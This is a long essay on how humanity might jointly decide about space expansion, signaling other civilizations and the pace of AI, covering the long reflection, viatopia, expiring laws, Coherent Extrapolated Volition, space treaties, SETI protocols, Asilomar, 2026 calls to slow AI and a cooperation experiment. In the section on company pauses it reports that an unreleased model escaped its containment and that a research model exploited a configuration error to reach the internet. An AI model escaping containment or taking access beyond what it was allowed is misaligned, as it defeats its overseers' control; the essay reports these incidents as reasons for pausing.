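Goldstein and Salib argue that a long reflection could be illiberal despite sounding liberal. Free societies tend to produce economic growth, and growth transforms how people live. At 3% a year, output would be about 370 times larger after 200 years (they give a figure of roughly 360). If growth continued, the radical changes that the reflection was meant to prepare people for would arrive before it ended. A 200-year reflection could therefore finish before those changes only by blocking even modest growth, which would require coercion. They wonder whether it would mean banning space settlement and AI development.

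Goldstein and Salib also consider a version without coercion, in which the reflection happens within an ordinary liberal society. They aren't sure what new process anyone is proposing in that case, since such societies have been debating and revising their values for centuries.

One reply is that only irreversible steps need to wait. World output has grown roughly a hundredfold since 1820 without intergalactic expansion, though that growth did cause some permanent losses, such as extinct species. Growth might also continue for a long time under a ban on travel to other stars. People currently use energy at about one nine-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. If their energy use grew by 3% a year, they would need all of that sunlight in about 300 years, and the Sun's whole output about 700 years later. They could therefore spend about a thousand years reflecting before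 a lack of energy limited growth within the solar system.

But growth would make the ban much harder to enforce. A launch that would take the world's entire output today would take about a quarter of 1% of the world's output after 200 years of 3% annual growth. More and more parties could afford to break the rule, and the enforcers would need to watch all of them. So Goldstein and Salib are right to expect some coercion, even if growth itself doesn't have to stop.

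Their objection is hardest to answer for the pace of technology. Growth over centuries depends on new inventions, and people can't take back a discovery once it has spread. A rule that barred only irreversible inventions would require someone to recognize them before anyone made them.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* suggests reflecting while economic growth and space settlement continue. It argues that war and commerce reward people for understanding the world, and that without this incentive, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or useful for attacking opponents. If the economy didn't grow, people could get richer only at one another's expense, so they would put more effort into politics and use moral arguments as weapons. The essay mentions Japan's centuries of isolation, which led to no great advance that its author knows of.

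One isolated country is weak evidence about how a peaceful world would think. The argument also supports continued growth much more strongly than early settlement. Competition at the frontier would reward settlers for moving fast, whether or not they had good values, and people who changed their minds halfway through couldn't call the probes back.

### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines this as a stage from which society is likely to reach a nearly ideal future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. MacAskill thinks people can identify such a stage without knowing their destination, just as lost adventurers can climb to higher ground and look around before they know where to go.

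He contrasts this with utopianism, which aims directly at an ideal society, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He rejects utopianism because past utopias usually look terrible to later generations. He thinks solving problems one at a time gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, and decision-making in which better arguments win over time. A viatopia should also keep a wide variety of futures possible.

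Goldstein and Salib question MacAskill's formal definition of a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Suppose a small group of well-meaning people could attempt a coup with a 20% chance of success, and success would create a society worth 50% of that outcome. Keeping markets and democracy would certainly create one worth 45%. The coup has an expected value of only 10%, but only the coup could produce a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which strategy MacAskill's view recommends.

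This is a good reason not to treat the 50% mark as a target. But the definition only specifies which societies count as viatopias, so someone who accepts it can still compare expected values and reject the coup.

In the forum discussion *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, one commenter proposed markets as the best path to viatopia, with taxes on harmful side effects and rules against concentrated power. Another replied that even perfect markets guarantee only that nobody can gain without someone else losing. This can be true even when one person has nearly everything and billions are poor, the reply argued, so a good outcome may depend mostly on redistribution. The first commenter agreed that redistribution matters.

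For these choices, the bigger difficulty is that parties can want everything on MacAskill's list and still disagree about how much of one good to give up for another. MacAskill asks whether people should accelerate AI to cure disease or slow down to gain wisdom and security. The older and younger parties in the earlier example could both want abundance and low risk and still prefer different launch dates.

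### Waiting is a decision too

Postponing a decision until everyone agrees is itself an indivisible choice, because the delay only works if everybody waits. It is also not neutral, since those who prefer waiting get what they want for as long as it lasts. If 60% of people want to settle other galaxies now and 40% want to wait, a pause that only a consensus can end lets the 40% block settlement for as long as they choose.

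A temporary delay also leaves some people permanently worse off. If the parties spend 50 years discussing when to launch superintelligence, almost everyone in the older party will die before they finish. Its members can reasonably complain that postponing the decision amounts to deciding against them.

People who want permanent silence have the opposite complaint, because a pause protects them only until it ends, and the silence is over if those who want to transmit win even once. A delay is easiest for both sides to accept if it has a definite purpose and length, such as 20 years to build defenses against a possible attack, and if those who lose by waiting get something in return, such as faster medical research.

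Both sides would also need a real part in the discussion. *Reading List Preview* raises the concern that the long reflection would attract people who like reflecting, and that they might conclude that anyone who disagrees hasn't thought enough. It notes that Ord compares the period to the Renaissance, in which most people alive at the time took no part.

### Rules that expire

Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after a set period unless people renew them. It considers this especially useful where nobody yet knows enough to decide well, as with the use of space resources and the rights of AI systems. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued in a letter to James Madison that every law should expire after 19 years, because he estimated that about half of the adults alive when it passed would be dead by then.

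Forethought's model is Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began in the 1960s with "interim agreements". After five years, they started negotiating "definitive agreements", which took effect four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

Intelsat's members could still bargain when the five years were up. An international telephone call needs a country at each end, so even the United States had reason to keep its partners. But if the temporary rules of a project to build superintelligence let one country control the finished system after five years, that country might no longer need the others. It could then refuse any change, and the rules would become permanent in practice despite the others' right to renegotiate.

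It also becomes permanent if it permits something irreversible. A five-year license to launch probes between galaxies lasts forever in its effects. Only the prohibitions are truly temporary, and they can be fragile. Suppose a ban on signaling comes up for renewal every 20 years, and each renewal has a 90% chance of passing. The chance that the ban survives ten renewals is

0.9^10 = 35%.

A ban that must be renewed ten times would need about a 99% chance of renewal each time to have a 90% chance of lasting through all ten. A ban that continued until a large majority repealed it would be much more likely to last, but a minority could then keep it in place indefinitely. Whatever the parties decide should happen on the expiry date will favor one side.

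A 20-year rule could outlast the conditions that justified it if AI does a century's worth of research in a year. Forethought suggests that a law could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a number of years. The term would then shorten as progress sped up, but a party that disliked the law might be able to end it sooner by running more computers.

Longer lives would weaken Jefferson's reasoning. In Bostrom's model of a successful superintelligence, people would live 1,400 years on average, and half the adults who had agreed to a law would still be alive about 970 years later. By then, a temporary rule might be the only one anyone remembered living under.

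### Doing what people would want

Instead of waiting for people to become wiser, an AI could try to predict what they would want if they were. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, proposed this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He gave the example of a man who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. The man asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knew this and wanted to help would give him box B. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence treat humanity's wishes in the same way:

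1. The AI models every living person.
2. It predicts what each of them would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wish they were. It also predicts how they would influence one another if they had developed further together.
3. It estimates how reliable these predictions are. Some wishes may be hard to predict, and one person's wishes may contradict each other.
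4. It looks for wishes that many people would share, and takes account of how strongly they would hold them.
5. It acts where the agreement is strong, and otherwise leaves the matter alone.

Yudkowsky wrote that in the fourth step, which isn't a majority vote, a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused wish held by 60%. He also thought blocking an action should be easier than bringing one about.

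This caution works well when the AI can safely leave people alone. But suppose that even after all this imagined growth, 60% of people would strongly want to signal a nearby star and 40% would strongly want silence. Their wishes conflict, so the AI doesn't act on either. If it then lets everyone do as they please, somebody transmits and the 60% get their way, while if it stops anyone from transmitting until there is agreement, the 40% get theirs. The AI therefore needs a default, just as a human assembly would.

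People who disagree about the signal might still agree on how to decide. Nearly all of them might want a vote, for instance, or a compromise in which they listen for 200 years first. The AI could then carry out that method. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this, because he meant it as a starting point that people with improved judgment could replace. But people whose values differ may also prefer different procedures, particularly if they can predict who would win under each.

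### A reflection that takes an hour

An AI could also do the moral thinking itself instead of predicting what each person would conclude. Goldstein and Salib describe a version of the long reflection in which a superintelligence does millions of years' worth of human thinking in an hour. This would remove the main drawback of waiting, because members of the older party wouldn't die during the discussion and nobody would have to hold back economic growth for centuries.

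Eight billion people together live through about 900,000 years of experience every hour and haven't settled what a good future is, so the amount of thinking isn't impressive in itself. Any advantage would have to come from thinking better, or from following one line of argument much further than a person could in a lifetime.

A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* doubts that more thought leads everyone to the same answer. Someone who reads world history before philosophy may end up with different values from someone who reads them in the opposite order, because each thing a person learns affects how they understand the next. The commenter also compares people judging unfamiliar futures to a high school student who is sure she wants to be a doctor, trains for ten years, and hates the job within a month. She wouldn't necessarily have learned this by thinking faster. MacAskill's reflection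 would include real experiments in living, which an hour of computation could only simulate.

The commenter proposes that society move forward in small steps, see what happens and discuss what to do next. That is sensible for new medicines or new kinds of schools, but by the time anyone learns how a hostile civilization responds to a signal, it is too late to decide not to send it.

### Why should the losers accept the verdict?

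Suppose an AI concludes that humanity should never expand beyond the solar system, and some would-be settlers strongly object. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI could tell them that they would agree if they knew more. That would be a powerful reason if it were true, because nobody else's values would be overruling theirs. It would probably be true if the AI acted only on almost unanimous wishes.

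But the settlers can't see their improved selves and may not trust the prediction. It also isn't obvious that they should defer to those selves. For example, the members of a religious community might lose their faith if they knew everything the AI knows. An atheist would say the AI had corrected a mistake, but the community might say the AI had replaced them with other people and asked those people what they wanted.

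Another commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* considers his true values to be the ones he would reach by a process he endorses. But he acknowledges that society might follow a process that he wouldn't choose and that doesn't lead to results he values. His view gives a party much stronger reason to accept the outcome of its own reflection than the outcome of everybody's.

Yudkowsky could also appeal to fairness. He hoped that including everyone would give people less reason to fight over who programs the AI. A party might accept a loss under a rule that gave it the same weight as everyone else. The settlers could still object that a process based only on people now alive ignores the trillions who would live on other worlds. Those who want space left wild could object that it ignores animals.

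Deferring to the AI that reflects for an hour is harder to justify, because its verdict doesn't include a claim that the settlers would agree, so its authority depends on the verdict being right. The AI might have an excellent record on scientific questions, but people can't check a verdict about the purpose of civilization the way they can check a prediction about an eclipse. If several AI systems, trained separately and given the evidence in different orders, all recommended staying home, the settlers would have more reason to listen. But if six recommended staying and four recommended going, the verdict would depend on which system people asked.

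Goldstein and Salib think supporters of such a reflection face a dilemma. Society could force people to obey the AI, which would be illiberal. Or the AI could argue for its conclusions in public like anyone else, but it might not convince people and so might change very little.

The parties could also choose an option in between, agreeing in advance that the AI's recommendation will stand unless, say, a third of all people reject it after ten years of study. This would give the AI real influence while letting a large minority refuse. But that minority could then impose whatever default applied after a rejection, and the parties would have to choose the default before they knew what the AI would recommend.

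Public approval would also mean little if the AI could talk people into anything. Wei Dai's list of flaws includes how easily plausible philosophical arguments lead people astray, and a superintelligence could presumably produce very plausible ones. The settlers would do better to have their own AI examine the case, look for tricks and present the strongest reply. If it still advised them to accept, they would have a reason to do so that didn't depend on trusting their opponents' AI. But an AI that faithfully served the settlers' aims might find no error in the other AI's reasoning and still tell them to vote for going, because they want to go more than anything else.

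## What real attempts at a common decision have achieved

Governments, scientists and companies have tried to make parts of the choices about space expansion, other civilizations and the pace of technology together, through treaties, professional codes, research moratoria and voluntary accords. Nobody has yet handed a choice of this size to an AI. Although the people involved had no superintelligent advisers and could usually change their minds later, their record is the best guide to what happens when one party could act for everybody and the others try to agree on a rule first.

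### Space law

In 1963, the United States Air Force released about 480 million short copper wires into orbit to test whether they would reflect radio messages around the world. Astronomers had protested that the wires might interfere with their observations, but nobody outside the American government could stop the launch. Partly because of this experiment, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires a country to hold international consultations before it goes ahead with plans that it has reason to think could interfere harmfully with other countries' activities in space.

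The treaty also bars countries from claiming the Moon or any other part of space as territory. Diplomats from the 28 countries then on the UN's space committee negotiated it by consensus, which in theory gave each a veto, but the United States and the Soviet Union settled most of the terms between them. The government in Beijing did not yet hold China's seat at the UN, and some of today's countries were still colonies. But China joined the treaty in 1983, and more than 110 countries are now parties to it, including every major space power.

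No member of the Outer Space Treaty has claimed land on the Moon or a planet. When eight equatorial countries declared in 1976 that they owned the parts of a valuable satellite orbit directly above them, other countries ignored them. The treaty's duty to consult has had less effect. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, without consulting anyone first, and left thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. Even a country that does consult can still go ahead despite objections, because the treaty gives no other country a veto.

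Countries have also given up little by keeping the ban on territorial claims, since none could have occupied the Moon anyway. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* argues that countries may find it easier to agree about the very distant future than about next year. A single country is less likely than humanity to survive for thousands of years, so it has less reason to care about gains that far away. It might then support whatever rule is best for everyone, to look cooperative at little sacrifice. 80,000 Hours adds that it isn't obvious this happens in practice. Even if it does, a government that accepts a rule because it hardly cares about the outcome has little reason to defend that rule when somebody is about to break it.

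The next attempt, the Moon Agreement, was more ambitious but achieved much less. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote in 1979. Countries that join must treat the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind, and must set up an international system for sharing them once mining is about to become feasible. In effect, the agreement postpones dividing them, as Forethought suggests doing for other stars. But governments that let the text pass could still refuse to join. In the United States, space enthusiasts campaigned against ratification because they thought companies would never invest in mines if a later conference could decide how much they owed to everybody else. Only 17 countries remain in the agreement after Saudi Arabia left in 2024, and the United States, Russia and China never joined.

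Some governments then answered the question on their own. A 2015 American law lets citizens and companies own the resources they extract in space, and 80,000 Hours describes similar laws in Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates. Defenders of these laws compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the ocean but fishermen own their catch. The comparison is less convincing when the resource doesn't grow back. If a company removes all the ice from a crater, it hardly matters that nobody owns the crater. The defenders' reasoning would also let somebody take Mercury apart to build solar collectors without claiming the planet.

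The Artemis Accords, a voluntary set of principles for exploring the Moon, support the American interpretation. The United States and seven partners signed them in 2020, and about 60 countries had signed by early 2026. Signatories agree that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory. They also agree to announce "safety zones" around their operations and to coordinate with anyone working nearby, which makes the old duty to consult somewhat more concrete. Countries that joined later had to accept the text as written. China and Russia have not signed and are planning a lunar research station with their own rules. A UN working group is also discussing space resources, but 80,000 Hours calls it slow moving.

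Sixty signatures are an achievement, and they may gradually turn the American view into accepted law. Signatures are less useful for controlling acts that any one capable country can carry out. Several countries have promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites, for example, but of the four that have destroyed a satellite this way, only the United States has made the promise. One more test by China, India or Russia could scatter debris through orbits that everyone uses.

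### Who may answer a signal

Astronomers who search for other civilizations wrote rules for themselves before governments showed much interest. In 1989 the International Academy of Astronautics (IAA), an association of space experts, adopted a declaration under which scientists who detect a signal should check it, tell the world, and send no reply until international consultations have taken place. The IAA's committee on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) adopted a shorter version in 2010. According to Bilder, signatories of that version promised to seek the "guidance and consent" of a broadly representative body, such as the United Nations, before replying.

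Nobody has detected a signal, so this rule hasn't been tested. It also doesn't cover unprompted messages, which a second declaration, drafted in 1995, would have covered. The draft called for a representative international body to decide whether to send a message on behalf of all humankind, rather than any one country or group. Countries were to refuse to help anyone who transmitted without permission. Several space organizations endorsed the draft, but by 2020, according to Bilder, its sponsors had still not opened it for individual scientists and institutions to accept.

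The UN hasn't produced a common decision on sending messages to other civilizations. Its General Assembly briefly considered the subject in 1977 and asked for a document on it, but did not follow up. The IAA presented both declarations to the UN's space committee in 2000. In 2015, 28 scientists asked everyone to wait for a worldwide discussion before transmitting. That same year, supporters of transmitting founded METI International, which by 2017 had sent a message from an antenna in Norway. The message didn't violate the 1989 declaration, which concerned only replies, and METI International had never agreed to any other restriction.

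In 2022 the IAA's SETI committee set up a group to revise the post-detection protocols. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's consultation. In spring 2025 it asked committee members for comments, and about 15% replied. That August it invited more than 350 people, including space lawyers and early-career researchers, to comment on the draft, and 30 did. Of the 27 who rated the draft, over 70% (about 20 people) gave it at least 8 out of 10. The committee planned an anonymous online vote, to be decided by simple majority.

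Voting took place in December 2025 and January 2026. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2026) report in *A new version of the SETI protocols* a very high approval rate among those who voted. The IAA's trustees then adopted the declaration. It keeps the old emphasis on checking evidence and being open about it, as well as the rule against replying without consultations at UN level. It also extends the rules from radio signals to any sign of alien technology.

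The declaration is not binding, and the drafting group decided against asking for signatures because it regarded the rules as the shared responsibility of all researchers in the field. A footnote in the September 2025 draft excluded METI, the only kind of transmission people have made. The committee represents a small profession, and governments and the public had no vote, although they would have to live with the consequences of a reply.

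Under the draft, nobody should reply "pending the outcome" of consultations, so silence is the default while the talks continue. But the consultations have no procedure yet. A separate agreement would have to specify whether each country has one vote, whether a few countries can block a reply, and what happens if the talks fail. A government could draw out the talks to prolong the silence, or ignore them and reply.

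Some experts want a binding treaty instead, which would give countries without large telescopes a part in the decision. Bilder sees no urgent need for one, because contact is unlikely soon and he expects professional researchers to follow the voluntary rules in most cases, though perhaps not under strong pressure from their governments. He also warns that a treaty with few members might weaken rules that scientists already respect, which is a reasonable concern given the Moon Agreement. He would prefer a UN declaration, which governments could accept more easily and which might later become law.

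A declaration might well restrain astronomers, who need their colleagues' trust and a job at an institution. It would do less to restrain someone who is rich enough to build a transmitter and doesn't care what astronomers think.

### Why a few scientists could agree

Biologists have stopped some of their own work. In the early 1970s, they learned to join DNA from different species. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to combine DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents with DNA that could enter a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Other scientists were alarmed, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the most worrying experiments until they could assess the dangers.

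About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. After three days of argument, they voted by a show of hands, with only a few against, to replace the pause with safety rules that were stricter for potentially more dangerous experiments. They agreed that some experiments should still not be done. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause while it lasted.

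The organizers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. The public, which would have shared the danger of an escaped microbe, had almost no part in the decision. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted some recombinant DNA experiments for several months while a group of residents, few of them with any scientific training, studied the issue. The group concluded that the work could continue with some additional safeguards, and the council agreed.

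The Soviet Union was harder to include. Some of its scientists attended the Asilomar meeting, but its government was secretly building up a biological weapons program that would use genetic engineering, despite having signed a treaty banning such weapons. The researchers' promise did not restrain a state that wanted the same techniques for weapons.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life on Earth uses only one form of each of the main types. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. People's immune systems might fail to recognize it, and so might the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, so it could spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had worked toward making such cells. The group asked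 researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. They thought the technology was at least ten years away.

Their warning has received wide support, but researchers still disagree about which work to forbid. Single mirror molecules might make useful medicines, because the body breaks them down slowly. A working mirror version of the machinery that makes proteins could supply these molecules cheaply, but it would also be a step toward a mirror cell. A rule that forbids only the last step is easy to accept but leaves little time for enforcement. An earlier limit is safer, but it blocks useful work by people who don't intend to make a bacterium.

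Several things made these agreements easier than a worldwide decision about AI. Only a few hundred people had the necessary skills, and most of them knew one another or needed the same funders. At Asilomar, the researchers themselves were likely to be the first to catch an escaped microbe. Both groups also acted before companies had invested much money. Scientists could get nearly all the benefits of mirror bacteria in other ways, and Berg's colleagues expected to resume most of their experiments within months. The participants all wanted to avoid the danger and disagreed mainly about how large it was. Evidence and discussion can reduce that kind of disagreement.

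Even a small profession can fail to control its members. At an international summit in December 2015, scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies from genetically edited embryos until the work was safe and had broad support in society. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. His work harmed a few people and the field's reputation, so punishing him could still discourage others. But a single release of a mirror bacterium might do irreversible harm, and punishment would then come too late.

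### Calls to slow down AI

Many more people have a stake in the pace of AI, and companies have far more money invested in it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on the development of superintelligence. The ban would end only when scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably, and when it had "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

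The two conditions work like a high voting threshold with a ban as the default. But the statement contains no method for measuring public buy-in. Buy-in might require a majority of the world's population or a majority in every country, and a fearful minority could reasonably ask for more than either. The signatories also could not impose the ban. Companies continued their work, as they had in 2023 when the same institute asked for a six-month pause in a public letter.

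In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more modest request. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories wrote that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. More time might allow better security and oversight, but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

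On September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On November 30, Amodei published a second part with detailed proposals for American law. A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published their own plan. The table draws on Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) and a longer account in Chinese, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

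| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| What to limit | How fast AI improves itself, and the training and use of the most powerful models | How much smarter than people AI may become |
| What a company must do first | Assess risks, pass independent audits, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one | Prove that its safeguards work at one level before moving to the next |
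| How to measure capability | A regulator decides | Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text |
| Who enforces the limit | A government body that can block training or release | Not specified |

Amodei's waiting period would slow AI without stopping it. Suppose a company would otherwise use each model to help build a much stronger one every six months. Waiting 60 to 90 days each time would lengthen the interval to eight or nine months at most, or less if researchers made good use of older models in the meantime. Regulators could extend the wait, and there would be limited exceptions for safety work.

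The limit on intelligence that Altman and Brockman propose could hold AI back for much longer, but only if everyone measured intelligence the same way. Pachocki concedes that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They say they would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control. Ya Libnan describes reports that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

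### The case against slowing down

President Donald Trump has long maintained that regulating AI would hold back American innovation and help China take the lead (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). A country that slows down alone doesn't remove the danger from AI built elsewhere, and it may lose the power to defend itself or to influence the rules. This is a strong argument against slowing down alone, but a weaker one against a joint limit, unless the other side would refuse the limit or could secretly break it.

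David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that the burden would fall on the wrong companies. Audits and outside evaluators cost about the same for a small company as for a large one. If they cost $50 million a year, for example, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend half. Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to keep competitors out. He adds that the plan would not work for the many small, specialized models that businesses now use. If he is right, a rule meant to reduce danger could concentrate control over AI in a few companies.

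Amodei answers that the rules should cover only companies that build the most powerful models or come close. But he leaves regulators to decide where to draw the line, and small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and modify. A line high enough to protect startups would miss some of these models.

The companies asking for limits also have interests of their own. Anthropic first sold shares to the public eleven days before Amodei's second essay. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that slowing down suits the leading companies because each new model costs much more than the last and investors want profits. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress became public and gave the company's critics more to object to. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation of regulatory capture, saying that real capture usually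 happens slowly and out of sight, whereas business loses influence when an issue becomes politically prominent, as AI has. UA.News reports both views.

People who profit from faster progress have interests too. Jensen Huang, who ran the chip company Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, and fewer new models would mean fewer chip orders. These arguments can still be sound, but the examples fit the earlier suspicion that each party favors the rule that suits it.

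Delay can also lead to deaths, as in Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also believe AI could help create a dramatically better future. If AI would soon produce treatments that saved 100,000 lives a year, a six-week delay would lead to about 11,500 more deaths. Nobody knows the real figure, and a disaster could kill far more people.

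Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down might also be breaking laws against cartels. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. This legal risk strengthens the case for setting any common pace by law, as Amodei wants.

### Company pauses and the White House accord

Some companies have paused training without waiting for a law. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September it again stopped training its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

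That second pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they said they hadn't verified the fixes.

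Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next top model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company wanted stronger safeguards first, and that Amodei said no accident had caused the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the lost time. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

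These pauses are real decisions to give something up, but one company makes, interprets and ends each of them by itself. They can improve that company's safety, but they do little to slow AI development worldwide if rivals continue. If the leading company is four weeks ahead and pauses for six, the most advanced AI arrives at most four weeks later, because a competitor has caught up by then. If a company in second place pauses, the date may not change at all.

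The Trump administration has preferred a voluntary agreement. On September 29, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's approach of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap as reliance on tech firms*, the one-page document says each company is to have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that checks whether the company fixes problems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but the government can't enforce it.

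On December 3, officials met the companies to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum standards for its controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review whether it has kept to the accord.

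Six executives could agree quickly because the accord requires little that conflicts with their plans. A company can follow every part of it and still develop AI as fast as before. Smaller developers and foreign companies aren't part of it, and the public had no vote. It could still be useful, since auditors might find dangers that a law could later address. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the United States had passed no new law to slow AI.

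### The United States and China

A limit on American companies would not cover China, the other country most able to build advanced AI. In May 2026, the United States and China held their first official talks about AI since 2024. In September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides would meet for the dialogue by November.

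The aims were fairly modest. In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent listed preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and warning each other about serious incidents. He also said neither side should have illusions about their differences over AI. None of these aims requires either country to slow down, which may be why both could accept them.

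Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese account mentions cooperating against security risks and keeping AI under human control. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". Neither side explained what these would be or when they would apply. By early December there was no public report of a formal session of the dialogue.

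Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Washington sees such rules as protecting an American lead that makes it safer to be careful, but Beijing sees them as slowing only China, which is a reason to distrust any talk of a common limit.

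No other country takes part in these talks, though all would share the consequences of a mistake. Two parties can reach a deal much more easily than two hundred, and a joint limit by these two might control the pace for as long as nobody else could match them. But a shared ceiling like the one in Plan A would need a measure of capability that both sides accept and a way to check the largest data centers on each side. Nothing the two governments had announced by early December included either.

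## What groups do in experiments

Historical treaties, codes and pauses differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which features made some succeed and others fail. In an experiment, researchers can change one rule and keep everything else the same. The volunteers usually play for small sums, but some of the games have the same structure as the choices about space and technology.

### A resource that later groups inherit

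In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) recruited Americans on an online marketplace for small jobs. Five people formed a "generation" and received a common pool of 100 units, from which each could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for another five people. If they took more, it stayed empty and all later generations earned only the 50-cent fee for showing up. After each generation there was an 80% chance that another would follow. A player could earn at most $1 from the pool and gained nothing by leaving units for later generations.

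When each player decided alone, 68% took no more than a fair share of 10 units. Even so, only four of the 18 pools that reached a second generation were full when it arrived, and none was full by the fourth generation. In another version, each player proposed an amount and everyone received the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools in that version lasted until their games ended.

Voting helped in two ways. A pool survives a median vote if at least three of the five players propose 10 units or fewer. If each player independently has a 68% chance of doing so, at least three do 81% of the time, but all five do only 15% of the time. Voting also raised the proportion of players who chose a fair share to 88%, perhaps because they no longer feared that others would take more. At that rate, a pool survives each vote about 99% of the time.

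In a third version, the vote bound only three of the five players, and the other two took whatever they liked. Hauser and colleagues ran simulations based on the participants' decisions and found that after 15 generations, 84% of the pools survived if the vote bound everyone, but only 1.5% if it bound three players. Voluntary agreements such as the Artemis Accords have the same weakness, since they don't restrain anyone who stays out.

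The result is encouraging for majority rule, but software enforced the vote, so nobody could disobey it. The vote also worked only because most players wanted to spare the pool. If three of the five had been selfish, the same rule would have emptied the pool and made the other two take part. Restraint cost each player at most about 50 cents, and when the experimenters made it more expensive, fewer pools survived. Only about half of the people who took the comprehension tests passed, and the results leave out the rest. A survival rate of 84% over 15 generations also implies only about 31% over 100.

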